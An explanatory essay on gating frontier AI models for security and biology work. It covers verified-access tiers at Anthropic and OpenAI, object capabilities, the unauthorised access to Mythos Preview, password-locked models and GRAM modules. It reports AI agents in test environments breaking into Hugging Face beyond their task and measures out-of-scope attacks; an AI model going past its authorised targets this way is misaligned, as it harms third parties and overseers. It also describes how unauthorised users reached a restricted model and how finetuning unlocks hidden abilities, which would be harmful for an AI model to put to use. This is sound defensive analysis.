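
On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, first to a short list of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

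A provider can apply such a list if it can identify each customer, which is manageable for 20 organisations. But someone has to approve every new name, whereas an ABAC rule automatically admits anyone with the right attributes. Whoever approves the names also doesn't have to give reasons. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, without any law or process.

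## Verified-access programmes now in use

Anthropic also began with a list of named participants when it first gave outside defenders a restricted model. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reported on April 7 that the company was offering them its unreleased Claude Mythos model under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The scheme started with about 50 participants, and in June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The aim was to let participants find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got similar models.

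Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams weaker safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Defenders needed such a programme because Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, as the company acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Many defenders also met high refusal rates across the leading models, including other companies', according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

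On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Organisations could now apply for Mythos under published conditions. This is closer to an ABAC rule than to a list of approved names, although Anthropic still reviews the applications and can reject an applicant who seems to meet the conditions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

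The tiers differ mainly in how much offensive work they allow. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. Red teams do much the same, but imitate the methods of a real attacker more fully. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets out these rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
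| **Work it unlocks** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Testing critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Main evidence** | Identity, and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
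| **Users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, but Anthropic does not list proof of that work among the requirements for this tier. The description is therefore similar to a claim typed into a chat, except that Anthropic knows who made it and can remove that person or business from the programme if the claim is false.

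Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does offensive security work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work.

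A company's in-house red team applying to Anthropic for verified access must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with a security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader and provide certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers documents it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

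Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for some other conditions. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network connections. An in-house team also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

When Anthropic approves an organisation, it checks two of the four conditions in the earlier exploit policy, the employer and the team, and accepts a general assurance about the device. But its published rules don't require a tester to prove permission for each target before asking for an exploit. The tester who named the payroll server while working on something else could probably do the same under these rules. Anthropic confirms that the team does legitimate testing in general, but relies on the team's honesty and later monitoring for each particular test.

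Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry payments between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its defensive work fits within the lowest tier.

The user limits reduce how many people could misuse the strongest permissions. Every administrator of the organisation's account counts towards the limit, and the organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. If it exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people.

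By default, approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems. A firm that wants to use the models for its customers needs separate permission.

### Giving out results instead of access

In August 2026, before it expanded the programme, Anthropic tried another way to share Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their tools in the same way.

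This design restricts the form of the answer, so the provider has less need to know the user's intentions. It also avoids some of the labelling problem described earlier, because the provider decides in advance what kind of output the product returns. But a list of flaws is still dual-use, because someone who scans a widely used open-source program could learn where it is vulnerable before its other users have installed a fix. A fixed product also cannot replace direct access for a penetration tester who needs a working exploit rather than a list of patches.

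### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now runs under the name Daybreak. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two tiers: Daybreak Blue for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red for more offensive work, such as testing whether an exploit works. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

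At launch, Blue relaxed the safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further for security work and for refusing less. To compare them, OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login system or combining several exploits, and measured how often each model complied:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
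|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One request, which only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with, was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. These cookies can let someone into another person's accounts without a password.

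The first two rows differ little because Blue relaxed one kind of content filter, the outer safeguards that screen requests, but Sol still had the other kind, the refusals that OpenAI had trained into it. A provider can switch off a classifier for individual users, but a trained refusal is part of the model, so OpenAI had to train another version to change it this much. The test is weak evidence of how well Blue serves ordinary defenders, because its requests resemble the work intended for Red. It also measured only whether a model complied, not how good the answer was.

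OpenAI has since extended Daybreak to newer models. On its current help page, OpenAI says Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red, although the company is working to change this. GPT-6.1 Terra also requires Red. Even after approval, these safeguards are relaxed only if the user or their software turns Daybreak on for the request.

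The same person can therefore be allowed to get help with offensive security work from one model but not from another, so each model would need its own columns in the access matrix. Separate permissions make sense if the models differ in ability, since the same request could produce a vague outline from one and a working attack from another. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework.

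### GPT-6 Cyber and authorised targets

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research, which it also rates Critical. A small group of Red customers got access first, with the rest to follow over the next few weeks. Each Red customer's organisation needs separate approval for this model, and its requests must by default come from a network on an approved list. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

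OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while carrying out a task. OpenAI drew on that incident to design a test called ExploitGym Honeypot (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). The test gives the model a difficult task in an environment that also contains services that are easy to break into, and the model has gone out of scope if it attacks any of them.

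Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the instructions it uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber never went out of scope. This is a large improvement, but the test covered only one kind of opportunity to go out of scope, and real networks could contain others.

Training of this kind makes the model less likely to move from the payroll server to the machine next to it. Identity checks address a different danger, which is that the person setting the scope may be an attacker. If an attacker names a hospital's server as the authorised target, a model that stays within scope will still attack it. OpenAI therefore still has to find out whether it can trust the user, and its rules require users to own the target, operate it or have explicit permission to test it.

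It is less clear how much additional ability GPT-6 Cyber gives its users. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most security tasks. In an early project, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as highly severe. But Riley reports that Irregular tested both models and found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, much of the benefit to approved customers may come from the model being more willing to help and staying within bounds, and only some from greater skill.

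### Biology needs a separate permission

Anthropic's programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security team in the highest tier gets no extra help with virology. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has one for biology called Rosalind Biodefense. In 2026, Carter and Butchello proposed a framework for managed access to AI tools in biology, which limits use to people who meet certain conditions.

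The evidence used to show that a cybersecurity request is legitimate does not transfer easily to biology. A security test is legitimate if the owner of the computer system permits it, and a company can put that permission in writing. A virus has no owner who can approve a question about it. The nearest equivalents are an employer's biosafety rules and government approval to handle a pathogen, but these apply to laboratory work, not to particular questions.

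A mistaken approval could also do more lasting harm in biology than in cybersecurity. If a tester misuses an exploit, the software's maker can release an update that fixes the flaw for every customer who installs it. Developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer than writing most software updates.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Verified access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on access to models. Organisations had spent the two months before the article lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm that gets a strong model early could find flaws and build products that its rivals cannot match.

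Axios also notes that selective access helps the AI companies make money from models they might otherwise have to withhold, when both were considering going public. That doesn't make their safety reasons insincere, but a company that judges whether an applicant is trustworthy may also want that applicant as a customer. It may also compete with the applicant, since Anthropic sells its own security product.

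Anthropic's October rules resolve part of this objection. A firm can now see what evidence it needs, reapply a week after a refusal, and use a lower tier while it waits for a higher one. Publishing the conditions also makes favouritism easier to spot, because a rejected firm can compare its evidence with the list. Still, Anthropic says meeting the conditions does not guarantee approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. An independent appeal would address the conflict of interest more directly than a longer list of conditions.

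A provider could avoid choosing who gets its strongest models by offering them to everyone or to nobody. Offering them to everyone would also help attackers, while offering them to nobody would deny defenders the time that Glasswing was meant to give them. Even critics of gatekeeping can accept a head start for some defenders. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, calls restricted access a practical response but worries about who gets left out.

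### Defenders who do not qualify

O'Shei is concerned about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and large companies build into their products. Those companies can afford the contracts and compliance work that come with restricted models, but most volunteers cannot. If similar models become widely available, attackers could use them against projects whose maintainers never had early access.

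Both companies have tried to include such people. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers apply for Defense Access as individuals, and set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. In October, Anthropic (2026) also launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. OpenAI is extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. These offers weaken O'Shei's objection, though a volunteer who receives a long list of flaws still needs time to fix them. Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found many vulnerabilities, but concedes that the partners have not yet reduced the overall risk enough.

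People who work alone have fewer options for offensive security research. At Anthropic, an individual can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A freelance tester might register a business and qualify through an accreditation or a CVE credit in its name. A business with neither needs two certified testers to qualify through the route for smaller firms, so someone with no colleagues could not use it. Excluding individuals makes verification easier, because a firm has clients and a public record, but it uses formal employment as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

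Daybreak is not available in every region, so a competent defender in an unsupported country cannot gain access by providing better evidence. OpenAI also does not approve anyone whose identity check shows that they are under 18, and it requires individual users to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Verification can also fail people who qualify. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a fault in its process, and told them to apply again.

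People left out of these programmes can reasonably use the public models to review code or sort through security alerts, which Anthropic says those models can do. The public models are less useful for confirming that an exploit is real, because their safeguards may block that work. Defense Access would suit an adult with an ID who took part in a cyber defence competition like the one Campbell and colleagues studied, but a 17-year-old competitor could not get help through Daybreak.

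### Monitoring as the price of access

Anthropic requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. By default, its staff may also review conversations that its automated systems flag. Security teams have good reasons to dislike this, because their prompts may contain a client's private code or describe an unfixed flaw, and anyone who stole the records would learn where to attack.

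A provider has a strong reason to ask for these records, because an identity check happens only once and, as the Ivins case suggests, a dangerous insider can pass it. Monitoring can catch a verified tester whose requests start to look like an attack.

Some organisations can share less data with the provider. Those that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing serves customers who have a no-retention arrangement and want GPT-6 Cyber.

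These arrangements mostly help organisations, so independent researchers who want the same privacy have fewer choices. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies can use Claude, does not yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. Applicants who would accept monitoring have to use Claude another way.

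### Blocks that approved users still meet

Neither company removes content filters for the people it approves. Anthropic adjusts its cybersecurity safeguards to each tier, but warns that users may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. It treats these as errors to reduce. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system with traffic until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

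OpenAI said in its August announcement that Blue removes the outer guardrails that screen requests to Sol. According to its help page, however, the system may still block, slow or redirect an approved user's request, or the model itself may refuse it, if the request seems high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, did not complete 5% of the requests in OpenAI's test.

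Both programmes are therefore versions of weak replacement. They go a little further than Wybitul's proposal in one respect, because the filters for approved users still check for signs of harmful intent as well as the subject. Suppose a penetration tester with Red Team Access asks for an exploit for a client's payroll server, and later for a program that would wipe every computer the client owns. Anthropic's rules allow the first request and forbid the second, but her credentials are the same for both, so the provider has to read the requests to tell them apart.

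## Object capabilities: permission carried by an unforgeable reference

The penetration tester's credentials describe only her, so they can't be used to distinguish the exploit from the wiping program. An object capability is a narrower permission that refers to one particular thing, such as a file or a server, and a request succeeds only if it includes that capability. A tester using object capabilities would hold a separate one for each thing she may use and hand over only those a given job needs.

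### The rules of an object-capability system

Dennis and Van Horn described the mechanism in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about computers that run many people's programs at once. Each computation has its own list of capabilities. Every entry points to one object, often a stretch of memory, and states what the computation may do with it. For example, "R" lets it read the memory as data, and "RW" lets it read and write. A program asks for an object by giving the position of its entry on the list, so it has no way to ask for an object that isn't listed. It cannot add entries itself, because only the core of the operating system can change the list.

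Miller and colleagues describe the form that most capability systems have taken, in which programs are themselves objects and send each other messages. It has four main rules:

1. A program can have a reference only if it started with it, created the object, or received the reference from a program that already held it.
2. A reference both names the object and gives permission to use it.
3. For every action, a program has to choose which of its permissions to use.
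4. A program can pass a reference to another program only if it already holds a reference to that program.

Rule 3 excludes ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to everything a program does. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door without a lock that opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. File access on Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, works this way. A program requests a file by name, without specifying which permission it is relying on, and the system checks whether the program's user may open it.

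Rule 4 limits how far permissions can spread. To let a spell-checker read a document, a text editor needs a reference to the document and a reference to the spell-checker, through which it sends the document reference. If no chain of references leads from these two programs to an email program, neither can give the email program access to the document.

People often explain capabilities as keys that their holders can copy and give to anyone. Miller and colleagues show that keys follow only some of the rules:

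| | Access-control lists | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a thing always gives permission to use it** | No | No | Yes |
| **The user must choose which permission to use** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Passing on a permission requires an existing connection** | Not specified | No | Yes |

A provider that serves customers over the internet mostly has to work with keys. Inside one computer, the operating system can tell a reference from ordinary data and control how each moves. But the API key that a customer's software sends to a model provider is just a string of characters, so anyone who has it can pass on a copy. In 2015 Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that Miller and colleagues answer objections to capabilities by pointing to extensions of the model. They had in effect already answered him in their paper, where they say that all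 the major capability systems include these extensions. Still, his complaint is a fair warning to a model provider, because the provider benefits from a rule only if its own system enforces it.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard argument against ambient authority comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, where the events took place about eleven years earlier. They involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run:

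1. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. SYSX was the directory where the compiler itself was stored.
2. To let it write this file, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. Tymshare also kept its billing records in that directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
4. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name (SYSX)BILL.
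5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The system saw the licence and agreed, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler had Tymshare's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which permission it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

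Making the compiler check file names would have worked poorly, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and a few could legitimately write to SYSX. Blocking only the name (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The operating system's own rules were also getting worse, as engineers opened holes in programs that had been secure when they added permissions and broke working programs when they added restrictions. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for whether a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

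Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its own licence and its user's permission. The compiler could now open the debugging file under the user's permission, and the system would refuse if that file was (SYSX)BILL. But some programs needed more than two sources of permission, and things other than files also needed protecting.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to only one file in SYSX, the statistics file. The user would pass it a reference to the output file instead of typing a name. A user without a reference to the billing records could not pass one, so the compiler would not need to check permissions. The compiler could still make mistakes. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its capabilities until one works is easy to confuse, even if each capability is secure.

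### Is a language model a confused deputy?

A language model resembles Hardy's compiler. The provider has given it knowledge of virology and programming, which it can apply to whatever text it receives. Anyone who asks for an exploit is trying to use an ability that the provider put there, much as the user who typed (SYSX)BILL used the licence Tymshare had given the compiler. The model's access to its knowledge is ambient, because a request doesn't have to carry permission to use it.

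Content filters then correspond to the checks on file names, and they have similar problems. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one way of finding software flaws but also flagged more routine debugging, just as each new restriction at Tymshare broke legitimate programs. Hardy's story suggests that better checks will still have this trade-off as long as the deputy can use all its authority for everyone.

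But Hardy's remedy does not transfer directly to language models. The compiler had to go through the operating system to open a file, so the system could require a reference at that point. A model makes no separate access request when it uses what it learned in training. It computes answers about vaccine design and about evading the immune system with largely the same weights, so there is no obvious place to put the check unless developers can confine restricted abilities to separate modules.

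The person running Hardy's compiler already had authority to write to some files, and Hardy wanted the compiler to stay within that limit. People who use a language model have no prior authority over its knowledge, and the service exists to give them access to it. The provider therefore has to decide who gets each capability before anyone can present one, so it still faces all the difficulties of checking identity and intent. An object-capability system can limit who passes on access to the model, but it can't control what users do with answers they have already received, including copying them to others.

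The comparison works much better for a model that acts through tools. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email, customer database and servers. Each action passes through software outside the model, and that software can require a reference, just as an operating system does. An agent summarising emails could hold a reference to the inbox but none to the database. Even if an email told the model to copy customer records and the model tried to do so, the attempt would fail.

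### What could a capability point to?

A capability has to refer to something definite, and the provider should be able to specify it precisely. For help from a language model, that could be a whole model, a category of answers, a bounded task or a target system. If the capability is to replace filters in the strong sense, software has to enforce its limits without reading the text.

A whole model is the easiest to specify, because it already has a name and runs on servers the provider controls. OpenAI can give a customer GPT-5.6-Cyber while withholding GPT-6 Cyber, and its servers can enforce that without reading the prompts. But the customer can then get anything the model can produce, including the wiping program, unless a filter or a trained refusal blocks the request.

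Restricting access to a model also withholds only the abilities that public models lack. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so even if Mythos 5 is withheld, Fable 5 has much the same knowledge and needs content filters to restrict its use. A public model that had never learned to write advanced exploits would not need a filter for them.

Permission for a category of answers, such as detailed virology, would fit users' needs more closely. A provider could easily issue a "detailed virology" token and require a researcher to attach it to her request, but the token only replaces the lookup of her attributes in an attribute-based access control (ABAC) system. The provider still needs the same classifier, with the same errors, to withhold virology answers from everyone without a token.

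A bounded task avoids some of this by restricting what the user can ask for. Claude Security, for example, scans customers' code without letting them prompt Mythos 5. In capability terms, the customer holds a reference to the scanner, and only the scanner holds a reference to the model. The provider specifies the task once, in the scanner's program.

But such a scanner is itself a deputy. Suppose it can read the private code of a hundred clients, and one client types the name of another's project. If the scanner looks up the name and uses its own access, it will send that client a list of a competitor's security flaws. As with the compiler, the capability solution is for each client to pass the scanner a reference to that client's code. Text inside the code might still steer the model, but a scanner that holds only this reference and returns its report only to this client would have no competitor's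 code to reveal. Someone has to design each bounded task in advance, so these tasks suit repetitive work such as scanning code much better than open-ended research, where the next question depends on the last answer.

For security testing, the target system is a promising object for a capability to refer to, because it usually has an owner who can grant permission. Under the earlier exploit policy, a tester could name the payroll server while working on something else. Under a capability scheme, the client would issue a reference to the payroll server, and the tester would pass it to an AI agent. The agent could connect to that server only through a gateway that required the reference, and the gateway would block any attempt to reach a neighboring machine. The gateway would only have to compare network destinations, not interpret the conversation.

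OpenAI leaves most of this work to its customers. According to its developer guide, *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's access programme covers the use of models but does not set up a customer's tools or define what a given test may target. The guide tells developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent acts, to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to block actions if no review is available. It also recommends separate limits on files and networks. Those limits can work without reading the text, but a reviewer of an ambiguous action will usually need to know what the agent was trying to do.

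A gateway does nothing if the model writes the exploit and gives it to the user, who can then run it against any vulnerable machine. It also may not protect the payroll server, because a successful exploit may give the agent control of the server, including the power to wipe it. The client could reduce that danger by issuing a reference to a copy of the server with no real data on it. A capability could replace much of the filtering for agents that stay inside such an environment, but not for virology questions, where the user wants the answer itself and there is no target to put behind a gateway.

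### The Mythos Preview intrusion

A handful of unauthorised people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the intrusion two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group had used the model regularly since gaining access and gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration.

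The group seems to have needed both credentials and the model's location. One member worked for an outside contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with this person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, says the members guessed the location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Shane Fry of the security firm RunSafe Security gave a simpler account in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that the users had reportedly gained access "by just changing a model name".

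If that is right, and the contractor's credentials were not supposed to cover Mythos Preview, the system broke two capability rules. Naming and permission were separate, since the group worked out the name from one source and got permission from another. The permission was also ambient, because credentials issued for other work applied to any model whose name the user could supply. The billing file at Tymshare was exposed in the same way. An object-capability system would have given the contractor a reference to each model it was evaluating, and correctly guessing another model's name would not have given the group access to it.

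Making the address impossible to guess would have been a less thorough repair. If it had ended in 32 random hexadecimal digits, there would have been about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible endings, so knowing how Anthropic named its earlier models would not have helped anyone guess it. Miller and colleagues call such an address a password capability. It both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it, but anyone who sees the address can use and share it.

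However, the contractor may have had permission to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems were affected. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in or whether the group still had access. If the contractor's employee had valid access and shared it, capability rules would have helped much less. Rule 4 controls which programs can pass references to each other, but members of a chat group can exchange passwords outside the system. An employee could even keep the credentials private and type in the others' questions for them.

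David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. Narrow references would limit what each person could expose, though not the number of people with access.

The group reportedly asked for simple things such as websites and avoided cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware says it did so to keep Anthropic from noticing. A content filter looking for dangerous requests would therefore have had nothing to flag, even though every request was unauthorised.

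### OpenAI's per-request setting

OpenAI has moved part of Daybreak away from ambient authority. A customer's software can include a setting called `access_programs.cyber` when it calls a model through the Responses API. The customer can set it to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red` to request that tier's safeguards, or to `standard` to keep the normal refusals. According to OpenAI, software that omitted the setting used to get the highest Daybreak tier available to it, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets the standard refusals.

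The old default resembled the compiler's licence. Suppose a security firm uses one approved project for two programs, one that develops exploits and one that sorts customer emails. If neither program included the setting, both got reduced refusals, which the email program didn't need. A customer who wrote "please include a working exploit in your reply" might then have got one. Under the new default, the email program gets standard safeguards unless its developer asks for something else.

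The change follows rule 3, because the software now has to choose the permission it uses. It does not follow rule 2, because anyone can read `daybreak_red` in OpenAI's documentation and put it in a request. The name alone therefore grants no permission, and OpenAI's servers still have to check whether the customer's project has approval. The setting is closer to the command that Tymshare added, which let a program declare whose authority it was using. The setting also doesn't specify a target, so a request marked `daybreak_red` could concern the payroll server or any other machine.

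A developer can also undo the benefit by adding the setting to every request, which is tempting when refusals interrupt legitimate work. The firm would be safer if it put its two programs in separate projects. The API key a program sends determines which project its request belongs to, and OpenAI lets only an owner of the organisation's account turn Daybreak on for a project. If the email program had a key from a project without Daybreak, adding `daybreak_red` to its requests would have no effect. Its key would work somewhat like a narrow capability, although anyone who copied it could use it. GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved networks gives some protection against the use of copied keys.

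Hardy warned that systems which add capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes end up with the disadvantages of both. Daybreak shows signs of this. When a request to GPT-6 Cyber fails, OpenAI tells customers to check the organisation, project, key, model name, setting and network address, and tells some to check how their data is stored as well. A single key that worked for only one model and tier would give developers fewer settings to get wrong.

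## Separating restricted abilities inside the model

OpenAI's Daybreak settings determine which safeguards apply to a request, but the model has the same knowledge whoever is asking. Suppose instead that a provider could store a model's knowledge of virology in a separate part and switch that part off for users without permission. The model would then lack the knowledge to answer the antibody question in detail, so rewording the question would achieve little, and no classifier would need to read the question or the answer.

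This would replace content filtering in the strong sense, and it would be more precise than withholding a whole model. The server could require a capability before switching on the virology part, which would provide the place for a check that Hardy's remedy needs. Wybitul outlined an untested version of this idea, called "expert modules", and researchers have now built small models that work roughly this way.

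### Passwords in the prompt

Earlier attempts put a secret in the prompt instead. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer medical questions only when the prompt contained a key made of ten random tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each question in the training data came with a helpful answer and a refusal, and training made the answer more likely when the key was present and the refusal more likely when it was absent. On medical and ordinary questions set aside for testing, three models chose correctly between answering and refusing at least 99.7% of the time.

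The researchers also tried wrong keys of three lengths, ten of each, and none worked. But this test is easy to pass, because a random guess has almost no chance of matching ten tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. An authorised user leaking the key is much more likely than a correct guess. All authorised users share one key, and the provider would have to retrain the model to change it.

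A provider could avoid leaks by keeping the key on its own servers and adding it only to verified users' requests. Everyone else would face a trained refusal, which is still a content filter. Guessing keys doesn't test whether an attacker could get past that refusal with an invented story.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built similar locks to find out whether a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities could miss one that was hidden. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by finetuning the models, or training them further on new examples.

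For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, finetuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Finetuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, even if they had different passwords.

People who can only send prompts cannot remove the lock, but someone who stole the model or a customer with finetuning access could do so with little effort. The ability was still in the model, and the password only affected when the model used that ability.

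### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for storing restricted abilities in separate weights (the numbers a model learns during training). The company AE Studio developed the method with Anthropic and calls it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and adds a smaller block, or module, beside it for each restricted subject. If *h*ᵢₙ is what enters the block and *h*ₒᵤₜ is what leaves it, then

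*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ)

*E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and the core's switch *m*₁ is always 1. In a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the vaccine researcher's settings would be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and an unverified account's would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). These settings resemble rows of Lampson's access matrix, except that the server enforces them inside the model.

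The switches are useful only if the virology knowledge ends up in the virology module. A model learns by predicting the next token of a text and then adjusting its weights to reduce its error. GRAM uses a label on each batch of text to decide which weights to adjust:

1. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the error, but the core and the model's other shared weights learn only part of the time. In the main experiment, that was half of the batches.
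2. On ordinary text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part, which teaches the core to work well whether modules are on or off.

The developer has to choose how often the core learns from restricted text. Learning from it more often improves the whole model, but also leaves more of the restricted ability in place when the module is off.

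### Measuring what a switched-off module leaves behind

To measure an ability, Roland and colleagues looked at how well a model predicts text on that subject. They compared it with an ordinary model of the same size that had learned from all the data. Let *L*(*s*) be the ordinary model's average prediction error on virology after *s* steps of training. The inverse, *L*⁻¹, gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular error. Then

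compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(error of the tested model) / *L*⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 5,000, its compute ratio is 0.5. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 with the module on and 0 with it off.

### The main experiment

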